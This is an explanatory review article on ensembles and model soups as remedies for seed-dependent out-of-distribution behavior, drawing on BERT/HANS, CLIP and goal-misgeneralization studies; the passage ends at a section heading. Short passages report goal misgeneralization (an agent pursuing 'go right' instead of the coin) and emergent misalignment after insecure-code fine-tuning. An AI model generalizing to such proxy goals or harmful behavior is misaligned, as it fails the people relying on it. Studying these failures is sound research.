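# Ensembling and weight averaging as remedies for seed-dependent out-of-distribution behavior

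## Why identical training can teach different rules

Ensembling and weight averaging both combine several trained neural networks into one predictor. An ensemble runs every network and pools their answers, while weight averaging averages their parameters, so only one network has to be run. Researchers study both as remedies for an instability in which two training runs with the same data and starting model can produce networks that score similarly on familiar inputs but follow different rules on unfamiliar ones.

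The instability is easiest to study in fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a large model to a particular task. A developer starts from a pretrained model, whose parameters (or weights) already reflect long training on general text or images, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Often the developer also adds a new output layer that produces the task's labels. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The order of the examples and the starting weights of the new layer are random, and sometimes dropout adds more randomness by switching off random parts of the network at each step. A random number generator makes these choices, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Changing the seed changes the order of the examples and the new layer's starting weights, while the data, the pretrained weights and every other setting stay the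 same.

Developers usually test a trained model in-distribution, on examples drawn the same way as the training data but kept out of training. Out-of-distribution testing uses inputs drawn differently, such as sentences with other structures, photos from another kind of camera, or speech from another population.

The intended rule is the one the designers wanted the model to learn. A proxy is a different rule that gives the same answers on the training data but not everywhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers from scratch to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One checks that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses; the other also checks that they nest properly, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. The test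 strings, such as ")(", had equal counts in an improper order, so the two rules gave different answers. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution. On the test strings, most of the models fell into two clusters, one that counted and one that checked nesting, and a few single-layer models judged by the first symbol alone. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the most influence on the outcome, but networks of two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on settings and seed. If the designers wanted the nesting rule, counting is a proxy that the training data cannot distinguish from it.

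### One hundred copies of BERT

The founding example for fine-tuned language models is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and made three passes through the data. They differed only in the starting weights of the output classifier and the order of the examples.

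The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. A developer with only these figures would have had no reason to prefer one run over another.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut it tests for is the lexical overlap heuristic, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. By that heuristic, "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor". Training seldom penalizes a heuristic that agrees with the intended rule on most of the training data, so HANS includes pairs for which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. On these pairs, the 100 models performed differently from one another.

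| Type of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
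| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some seeds produced a model that got every swapped sentence wrong, while others produced one that got about two thirds of them right. Even the better seeds had not really learned the intended rule, since the best model scored only 55% over all five types together, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The seeds therefore differed mainly in how heavily their models relied on the proxy.

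On passive pairs for which "entailment" is the wrong answer, by contrast, no model scored above 4%. On those for which it is the right answer, every model scored at least 99%, which shows that the models were answering "entailment" to nearly any passive. Changing the seed did not fix this, so a vote among the 100 models would repeat the error. HANS also tests a subsequence heuristic, by which "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". All the runs did badly on this too, with a mean of 5% and a best score of 14%.

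McCoy and colleagues attributed the variation to the loss surface. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and they supposed that it has many low points that fit the training data equally well. The starting weights and the order of the data would then determine, essentially arbitrarily, which low point a model reaches. If so, whether two models lie in the same low region, or basin, matters for weight averaging. To reduce the variation, McCoy and colleagues proposed giving models stronger built-in preferences among solutions and training them on data that covers more linguistic phenomena.

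### Images and speech

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a sharper split between seeds in models trained to judge whether two objects in an image were the same or different. They started from two versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained to match pictures with captions. One was a vision transformer and the other a convolutional network called ResNet-50. They fine-tuned each combination of model and training objects with five seeds, then tested it on one familiar kind of object and three unfamiliar kinds. The transformer trained on random squiggles did best, with median accuracy of 97% to 99% on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of real objects, but one of its five seeds did far worse on all three. The second-best combination, the ResNet trained on handwritten characters,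 had two such seeds. The researchers report that only the order of the training examples varied between seeds, so that order alone determined whether a model found the general solution.

Five seeds are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Unlike BERT's results, though, these runs fall into two separate groups, one that has more or less learned the relation and one that has not. A median hides the second group entirely, and the paper describes the gap in a footnote and an appendix.

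*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) finds the same instability in a much larger system, a speech recognition model built on a two-billion-parameter language model. The model was fine-tuned with six seeds from byte-identical starting weights. Across the seeds, error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the training corpus, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score. Turning dropout off left most of the variation in place on the fairness measures the paper rechecked, which points to data order, though the paper does not rule out small nondeterminism in the hardware.

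The fine-tuning seed does not always matter this much. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in seed, on synthetic statements about the geometry of cities, and then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. When they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each, the models kept generalizing well or badly regardless of seed, and only those near the boundary between the two changed much. In this setting, at least, the fine-tuning seed can change which solution a pretrained model reaches if the model is already close to two, but otherwise has little effect.

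### Underspecification and goal misgeneralization

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Let F* be the set of functions the model can express that have near-lowest error on that distribution. The procedure responds only to that error, so it returns an arbitrary member of F*. Even when F* contains a predictor that follows the intended rule, training may not return it.

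"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses an epidemic as its simplest illustration. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 grows at 0.1 a day, as does one with β = 0.3 and D = 5, but each early patient infects two others in the first case and one and a half on average in the second. The two models fit the early data equally well but predict peaks of different heights. In the paper's simulations, equally good fits gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

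Large image classifiers also vary more across seeds on corrupted photos than on ordinary ones. Fifty ResNet-50 models, trained on ImageNet photos with different seeds, had accuracies with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photos and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. For thirty fine-tuned copies of a larger pretrained model, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 1.9 points on photos with altered contrast. Accuracy on clean photos did not reliably predict which models would do well on the corrupted ones, so picking the run with the best validation score would not have helped.

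D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the proxy predicts *better* than the intended rule on the training distribution. For example, a skin cancer classifier can gain accuracy from the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any run that minimizes error well will use the ink, so all seeds will fail in the same way. The distinction matters because averaging can only help when runs differ.

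Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in systems that act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent crosses a level full of obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It followed the proxy "go right" instead of the intended rule, "reach the coin." Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and trace the failure to the same source, namely that two settings of a network's parameters can both do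 well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one training finds depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method toward some solutions over others.

In CoinRun, inductive bias seems to have determined which rule the agent learned, because the behavior was consistent across training seeds. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. Methods that combine runs without changing the data may therefore not correct the behavior.

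Commercial chatbots also learn proxies. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and found behavior such as rejecting facts when a question was in a particular format. They traced such failures to accidental correlations in the datasets that developers use to train a model after pretraining.

A "bad mode" is a harmful or wrong way of generalizing that some seeds produce and others do not. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, may be an example. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently across seeds in only two of twelve open models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored either 0.73 or 0.82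 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model in that comparison more harmful than its base model, so the seed affected only how much harmfulness increased.

### Three remedies and four measures

A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks, called members, by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, producing a single network. WiSE-FT takes a weighted average of the parameters of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

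Most studies of ensembling and weight averaging report average out-of-distribution accuracy. The 100 BERT models averaged 28% on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. A remedy should raise that average, but the average doesn't measure how much accuracy still depends on the random seed.

Testing whether ensembling or weight averaging reduces seed dependence requires repeating the whole procedure, because ten other seeds would give a different ensemble. The fair comparison trains all the members afresh several times and compares the variation between the combined models with the variation between single models, which for BERT on those pairs was a standard deviation of 12 points. A method can reduce this variation without improving anything else. If every repetition scored 28%, the combined models would be consistent but still wrong on most of the pairs.

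The worst outcome matters to anyone who will deploy only one model, and it is easy to miss. If one seed in five fails badly, as with the squiggle-trained transformer, three runs will include no such failure about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

A general out-of-distribution score can mislead because it mixes inputs where the proxy and the intended rule disagree with inputs where both give the right answer. The BERT models averaged 96% to 99% on the three groups of HANS pairs that the heuristics get right, and 28%, 5% and 13% on the three that the heuristics get wrong. These separate figures show that the models answered "entailment" almost every time a heuristic suggested it. The plain average of the six figures is about 57%, which could be mistaken for a weak grasp of syntax.

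## Averaging predictions: deep ensembles

A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks without changing the networks. The developer runs the same training with M different seeds and keeps all M networks. To label a new input, the developer feeds it to every network and combines the outputs by a fixed rule. The seed sets all the starting weights of a network trained from scratch, but networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, like the 100 BERTs, start out nearly identical.

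### Three ways to pool the answers

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. An ensemble can average the members' probabilities, average their logits and then apply softmax, or take a majority vote, in which each member casts one vote for its most probable label. If pₘ(y) is the probability that member m gives to label y, the two kinds of averaging are:

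- average probability: p(y) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y)
- average logit: p(y) proportional to exp[(1/M) Σ log pₘ(y)]

Averaging logits thus amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Averaging probabilities is far more common in research, according to Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

The rules can give different answers from the same members. In these invented cases, three members judge whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

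| Members' probabilities of "entailment" | Average probability | Average logit | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57, entailment | 0.61, entailment | non-entailment |
| 0.999, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.47, non-entailment | 0.80, entailment | non-entailment |

A vote ignores how much probability each member puts on its label. In an average of probabilities, a more confident member counts for more, but each of the M members can shift the result by at most 1/M. In an average of logits, which have no upper limit, one extreme member can outweigh all the others. When only a few seeds have learned the intended rule, averaging gives their predictions more weight than voting does if they are also more confident than the others, which is not guaranteed.

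In experiments, the best rule for combining predictions has varied with the setting. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined audio and video models on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, and found that logit averaging was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging was the least accurate, but it closed part of the gap when the researchers first calibrated each model by rescaling its logits so that its confidence better fitted the validation data. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) found that majority voting beat summing logits for networks hardened against deliberately altered inputs.

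Averaging the members' predicted probabilities never gives a worse log loss or Brier score than the members get on average, because both scores are convex functions of those probabilities. Log loss penalizes a low probability on the right label, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. The averaged prediction can still score worse than the best member, and the guarantee does not extend to accuracy.

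### What M models cost

The computation and storage an ensemble needs grow in proportion to M, both in training and in use. Abe and colleagues estimate that each of their ImageNet networks took about 48 hours of computing to train, or 192 hours for an ensemble of four. Fine-tuned ensembles take less computation to train because the members share one pretraining run, but every input still has to pass through every member. *Improving BERT Fine-Tuning via Self-Ensemble and Self-Distillation* (2020) uses the name "voted BERT" for an ensemble that adds up the probabilities of copies fine-tuned with different seeds, and proposes averaging the copies' weights instead to save memory and computation.

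Training and storing an ensemble takes less compute and space when each member is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen pretrained network. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained 261 members this way. Each had about 61 million trainable parameters, compared with 20 billion for full fine-tuning of the shared network. Running the ensemble still takes a lot of compute, because each adapter changes the computation inside the network.

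Another option is distillation, or training one "student" model to imitate the ensemble. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) distilled an ensemble of language models into a student eight times smaller that kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. This result does not show whether the student also follows the ensemble's rule on unfamiliar inputs.

A developer may not need to train all M models to judge whether the ensemble is worthwhile. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) shows how to estimate the error of a vote among many classifiers from only three of them. The estimate uses the classifiers' average error, so estimating a vote's out-of-distribution error requires labeled out-of-distribution examples.

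### A ceiling on the HANS vote

McCoy and colleagues did not combine their 100 BERT models, but we can use their published averages to derive a limit on what a majority vote of those models could score.

Take the subject-object swap pairs, on which the models' mean accuracy was 19%. For each pair, let a be the share of the 100 models that answer correctly. The average of a over all the pairs is also 19%, because both averages count the same right answers. A vote can be right on a pair only if a is at least one half (counting ties as right). Suppose that this is true of a share s of the pairs. Those pairs alone add at least s/2 to the average of a, so s/2 cannot exceed 0.19, and s cannot exceed 0.38. In general:

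share of items the vote gets right ≤ 2 × mean accuracy of the members

A vote of all 100 models therefore scores at most about 38% on subject-object swaps, well below the best single seed's 66%. On passives, where the mean is 1%, it scores at most about 2%. The upper bound for relative clauses is 66%, which matches the best seed's score. The bounds for prepositional phrases and conjunctions, 82% and 90%, are too high to rule out much.

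The vote would reach 38% on swaps only if exactly half of the models were right on 38% of the pairs and none were right on the rest. If 19 of the 100 models were right on every pair, the vote would score zero. The published figures do not show where the real vote would fall between these extremes. A small ensemble of lucky seeds could score above 38%, but the average over all possible draws of seeds could not.

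The bound applies to votes between two labels. BERT chose among three, but McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" for scoring. Counting votes for the three labels separately could lower the score on these pairs but not raise it, because it would split the votes for the right answer.

The bound does not cover averaged probabilities. If 19 models gave "non-entailment" a probability of 0.99 on some swap pair and the other 81 gave it 0.40, a vote would be wrong by 81 to 19, but the average probability would be 0.51 and the ensemble would be right. We can't tell from accuracy figures whether the better seeds were that much more confident. McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 models, so anyone can check this.

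The same inequality has a better-known form for errors, in which a majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as its average member. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give an example in which voting nearly doubles the error. Slightly fewer than half of the members are perfect, and the rest all fail on the same 10% of inputs. The average member errs on just over 5% of inputs, but the vote errs on 10%. Seeds would produce this pattern if just over half of them learned the same proxy.

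Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble "competent" if inputs that a minority of members get wrong are common enough relative to inputs that a majority get wrong. Formally, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the fraction of wrong members must lie between t and 1/2 at least as often as it lies between 1/2 and 1 − t. They prove that a competent ensemble never does worse than its members do on average. The condition held in most of their tests, including those on shifted versions of the image dataset CIFAR10, but was slightly violated on two language tasks. The BERT models clearly fail it on the subject-object swaps, since on at least 62% of those pairs most of the models must be wrong.

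An older argument for voting requires even stronger assumptions. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, describe a 1990 proof by Hansen and Salamon that the expected error on an example falls to zero as the ensemble grows, if each member is wrong less than half the time and the members err independently. Members that share a proxy violate both assumptions, and Opitz and Maclin note that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

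### Robustness beyond in-distribution accuracy

Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles usually beat their own members out-of-distribution. They asked whether the gain is larger than expected from the ensemble's better in-distribution score. Earlier researchers had plotted many networks' accuracy on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a shifted one and found that the points fall close to a line. A model has "effective robustness" if it lies above that line.

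Abe and colleagues drew the line from existing collections of 137 CIFAR10 classifiers and 78 ImageNet classifiers. They then gathered models trained with five seeds for each of ten architectures on CIFAR10 and three on ImageNet, and formed ensembles by averaging the probabilities of four of the five seeds. Of the shifted test sets, CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2 repeat the original collection process with new photos. CINIC10 has CIFAR10's classes but takes its images from ImageNet. CIFAR10C and ImageNetC add artificial damage such as blur and fog.

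The ensembles fell on the same line as the single models. For error on ImageNet against error on ImageNetV2, the fitted coefficient was 0.105 for 93 single models and 0.101 for 274 ensembles, and both lines explained more than 99% of the variance. The appendix prints identical figures for CINIC10 and CIFAR10.1, which looks like a copying mistake, so the ImageNet numbers are safer to rely on. The same pattern held for log loss and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures of similar accuracy. The one exception was a common measure of calibration, on which ensembles did somewhat better than the trend on CIFAR10.1 but not on the other two pairs of test sets.

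Strong evidence shows that an ensemble behaves like an ordinary, slightly better model under these image shifts. That evidence applies less well to seeds that learn different rules. The line is informative when in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy, which was not the case for the BERT models. Their MNLI scores were nearly equal, but their accuracy on the pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic ranged from 5% to 55%. An ensemble of such models could score anywhere in that range without departing from any trend with in-distribution accuracy.

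The design also provides little evidence about consistency between ensembles. Choosing four of five seeds gives five possible ensembles per architecture, and any two share three members. Their agreement would therefore overstate how closely two ensembles with no seeds in common would agree.

### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but four times the width. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. Ensembling and widening also tended to improve predictions on the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, about as high as between two equally good ensembles. The results were similar when they compared a VGG-11 ensemble with the same wide network and used CINIC10 as the shifted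 test set.

Abe and colleagues picked these pairs because they performed alike, so the comparison does not show that a larger network needs less compute. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network and concede that finding a single model to match an ensemble is not always easy. They dispute the belief that ensembles offer some protection against distribution shifts that a better single model lacks.

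Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a theory for this. They study random feature models, in which training fits only the last layer and the inner layer keeps its random starting values. When these models have more features than training examples and are trained without a penalty on large weights, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With finite budgets, M models of D features each come close to one model with M × D features. Their variance across seeds should also be about the same, since averaging M models divides the variance by M, and making one model M times wider does so approximately. Small neural networks trained on housing data behaved roughly the same way.

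If that held generally, a developer could reduce seed dependence by training one bigger network. But random feature models fit only the last layer, which is a linear regression, and its loss surface has no separate low regions for different seeds to reach. These models therefore leave out the process that McCoy and colleagues suspected in BERT, so the theory does not show that a wider BERT would settle on one rule.

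Work on language models has since found cases where ensembles outperform single models. Kim and colleagues asked how to use unlimited computing power when the amount of training text is fixed. As they enlarged a single, carefully regularized model, its loss fell toward a limit, and an ensemble of independently trained models had a significantly lower limit.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) respond to Abe and colleagues in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They measured the gain from ensembling as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble, across families of public language models and small models of their own. This gain shrinks slowly as models grow, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between 0.08 and 0.20. The part of the loss that a larger model can remove shrinks faster, with exponents between 0.16 and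 0.31. Beyond some size, splitting a fixed budget among several models should therefore give a lower loss than using it all on one.

In their measurements so far, pairs and triples of models usually had a higher loss than a single model with the same total parameters or training cost, though the gap generally narrowed with size. Some ensembles had a lower loss on specialized text such as chess games, sheet music in text form and mathematical proofs, where members could differ several times more than on other text. The prediction for larger models depends on both trends continuing. It also concerns average loss, which an ensemble can lower while still following a proxy on the inputs that matter.

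### Ensembles of fine-tuned transformers

Fine-tuned models tend to gain less from ensembling than models trained separately from the start. Theisen and colleagues fine-tuned 25 separately pretrained BERT models on seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and found that voting helped little on any of them. They attribute this to low disagreement between the models. The fraction of errors that a vote removes cannot exceed the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate, and that ratio was below one on every task. For the 100 BERTs on MNLI, two models disagreed on 6.9% of examples and erred on about 16%, so a vote could remove at most about 43% of the errors, and accuracy could reach at most about 91%.

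Ensembling fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model probably helps even less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared part of their training and then continued separately with the data in different orders. The more training the models shared, the smaller their ensemble gain was compared with that of independent runs. A curve fitted to these results predicts that models lose about 63% of the gain if they separate halfway through training and about 82% if they separate with a tenth of the training left. Pairs of LoRA adapters had a gain two to four times smaller than that of fully trained branches from the same late starting point. These models continued the same training rather than learning a new task, so the percentages are only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

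Adapter ensembles show a similar weakness in image transformers. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), full deep ensembles averaged 57.12% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and ensembles of LoRA adapters averaged 53.27%. A more efficient method, which builds each member by removing different attention heads (components that relate parts of the input to one another), averaged 56.5%. On the most heavily damaged images, it scored 36.79% and the full ensemble 35.97%.

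Ensembling adapters can still give useful gains when the members differ enough. Ying and colleagues entered their ensemble in the Algonauts 2025 challenge, where entrants predict brain activity in people watching video. They trained on episodes of the sitcom *Friends* and tested on an unseen season and on films, which were out-of-distribution. The predictions of their best single model correlated with recorded activity at 0.327 on *Friends* and 0.228 on the films. An ensemble of their best 15 models reached 0.341 and 0.247, relative gains of about 4% and 8%.

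Differences in seed alone may not explain that gain. Ying and colleagues describe their adapters as having different specializations, and attribute the ensemble's performance to the number, quality and diversity of its members. Adding members helped little once the ensemble was moderately large, since going from 15 to 261 raised the score on the films by only 0.001.

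## Averaging weights across runs: model soups

Weight averaging avoids an ensemble's running cost, because it produces a single network. Each parameter of that network is the mean of the same parameter over the members:

θ_soup = (1/M)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M)

Here θₘ denotes all the parameters of member m. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "model soup" for such an average over separate fine-tuning runs.

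### Why the members need a common starting point

Averaging parameters does not work in general. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, each of which multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. With the weights 1 and −1, one unit is nonzero only for positive x and the other only for negative x, so the network computes |x|. With the weights −1 and 1, it computes the same function. Averaging these two networks sets both weights to 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

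Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that large networks have the same problem on a far larger scale. The n hidden units of a layer can be arranged in n! orders, along with their connections, without changing the network's function. Two networks trained from different random weights will almost certainly end up with unrelated orders. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to change it.

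Earlier experiments reviewed by Wortsman and colleagues fit this account. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random starting weights but with the data in different orders, and averaging the two networks' weights produced a model that did no better than guessing. When the two runs shared the first part of their training and then separated, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model produced models at least as accurate as the copies.

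Such copies are linearly connected, meaning that the loss does not rise on the straight line between them. Song and Zheng also give a limit on how much the midpoint can lose:

loss(midpoint) − average loss of the two models ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The constant L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Halving the distance cuts the possible increase in loss to a quarter, so runs that stay close to their common starting point are safer to average. The inequality applies only to the loss on the data used to measure it. On the training data, a proxy and the intended rule both have a low loss, so a low loss at the midpoint does not show which one the averaged model follows.

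Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice on ImageNet and measured error across the plane in weight space containing the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones. The error formed a bowl on both ImageNet and shifted test sets, and none of the three models lay at the bottom. But when one run used a learning rate ten times higher, error rose between the two fine-tuned models.

### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

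If the members are close together, a weight average gives nearly the same output as an ensemble. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove this with a short calculation. Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for the input x, such as its logits, and let Δₘ = θₘ − θ_soup be the difference between member m and the average. For small differences,

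f(x; θₘ) = f(x; θ_soup) + ∇f(x; θ_soup)·Δₘ + terms of order ‖Δₘ‖²

The gradient ∇f measures how the output changes with each parameter. Now take the mean of both sides over all M members. The left side becomes the ensemble's output. On the right, the gradient is the same for every member, so it multiplies the mean of the Δₘ, and that mean is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. This leaves

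ensemble output − soup output = terms of order Δ²

where Δ is the distance from the average to the farthest member.

If its members' weights are close enough, a classifier soup approximates an ensemble that averages logits, in which one very confident member can outweigh several others. A single confident member that has learned the intended rule could then decide the soup's answer. When there are two labels and every member gives the wrong one the higher logit, the average does too.

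The terms that the calculation leaves out can favor either method. For two models mixed in the proportions 1 − α and α, Wortsman and colleagues derive the approximation

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (V − C)

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models. It is positive when the loss is bowl-shaped along that line, which favors the soup. V depends on how much the two models' logits differ, weighted by the soup's uncertainty. It always favors the ensemble, but it is small when the models are alike or the soup is confident. Once Wortsman and colleagues excluded the highest learning rate, the approximation usually predicted correctly which method would have the lower loss. In tests on pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, ensembles were generally more accurate than soups on ImageNet but less accurate on the shifted sets.

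### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup averages every model from a set of fine-tuning runs. One badly trained member can spoil it, so Wortsman and colleagues also give a recipe for a greedy soup, which admits members one at a time:

1. Fine-tune k models from the same pretrained weights, and measure the accuracy of each on a validation set kept out of training.
2. Rank the models from most to least accurate, and start the soup with the top one.
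3. Average the next model with the current members, and measure the accuracy of the result on the validation set.
4. Keep the new member if accuracy has not fallen, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no candidates remain.

By construction, the greedy soup never scores below the best single model on the validation set.

In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of a CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet. For each run, they randomly chose the learning rate, weight decay, number of passes through the data, label smoothing and image alterations. They also computed a shifted score, which is the average accuracy on five other test sets: newly collected photos, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual settings, and photos selected because earlier models got them wrong.

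| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |

The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models and still nearly matched the ensemble on both measures. The gains over the best single model were much larger on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. The uniform soup scored slightly below the best model on ImageNet but almost four points above it on the shifted sets.

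These figures also show the weakness of choosing members by in-distribution accuracy. The two best models on ImageNet were half a point apart there but four points apart on the shifted sets. Greedy selection raised the ensemble's ImageNet score and lowered its shifted score, and the greedy soup also did worse than the uniform soup on the shifted sets. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, reevaluated 70 of these models and found shifted scores from 36.71% to 50.67%. The model with the highest shifted score almost equaled the greedy soup on the shifted sets but scored only 78.11% on ImageNet, so a developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have passed it over.

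When seeds learn different rules, validation accuracy can be even less useful. A greedy soup of the 100 BERT models would rank and admit members by small differences in MNLI accuracy, which do not measure how heavily a member relies on the lexical overlap heuristic.

The CLIP experiment cannot isolate the effect of the seed, because the 72 models differed in their hyperparameters as well as their seeds. All the soups also came from the same pool of models, so the experiment does not measure how much two independently trained soups would differ.

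Wortsman and colleagues ran two smaller experiments in which only the seed varied. Averaging the weights of 20 such CLIP models improved accuracy but not calibration, whereas ensembling improves both. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP and a model pretrained on a smaller, less varied image collection, using five seeds for each. CLIP gained more from both soups and ensembles. Neither experiment measured whether the soups varied less than the single runs.

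The greedy recipe also worked on a much larger image model. It kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions, and the resulting soup reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet and 85.02% on the shifted sets. The version with the best validation score reached 90.72% and 84.38%.

Results on language tasks were weaker. For each of four text classification tasks, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of the language models BERT and T5, with 32 runs per model. Uniform soups never beat the best single model, and some did far worse. On a test of grammatical judgment where 0 is chance level, the smaller BERT's uniform soup scored 0.0, while its best single run scored 59.1. The learning rates in these runs spanned a factor of a thousand, which may explain the failures. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task and tied it in the other 10, as it would if the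 recipe had rejected every other candidate. None of these language tests was out-of-distribution.

### The conditions for averaging

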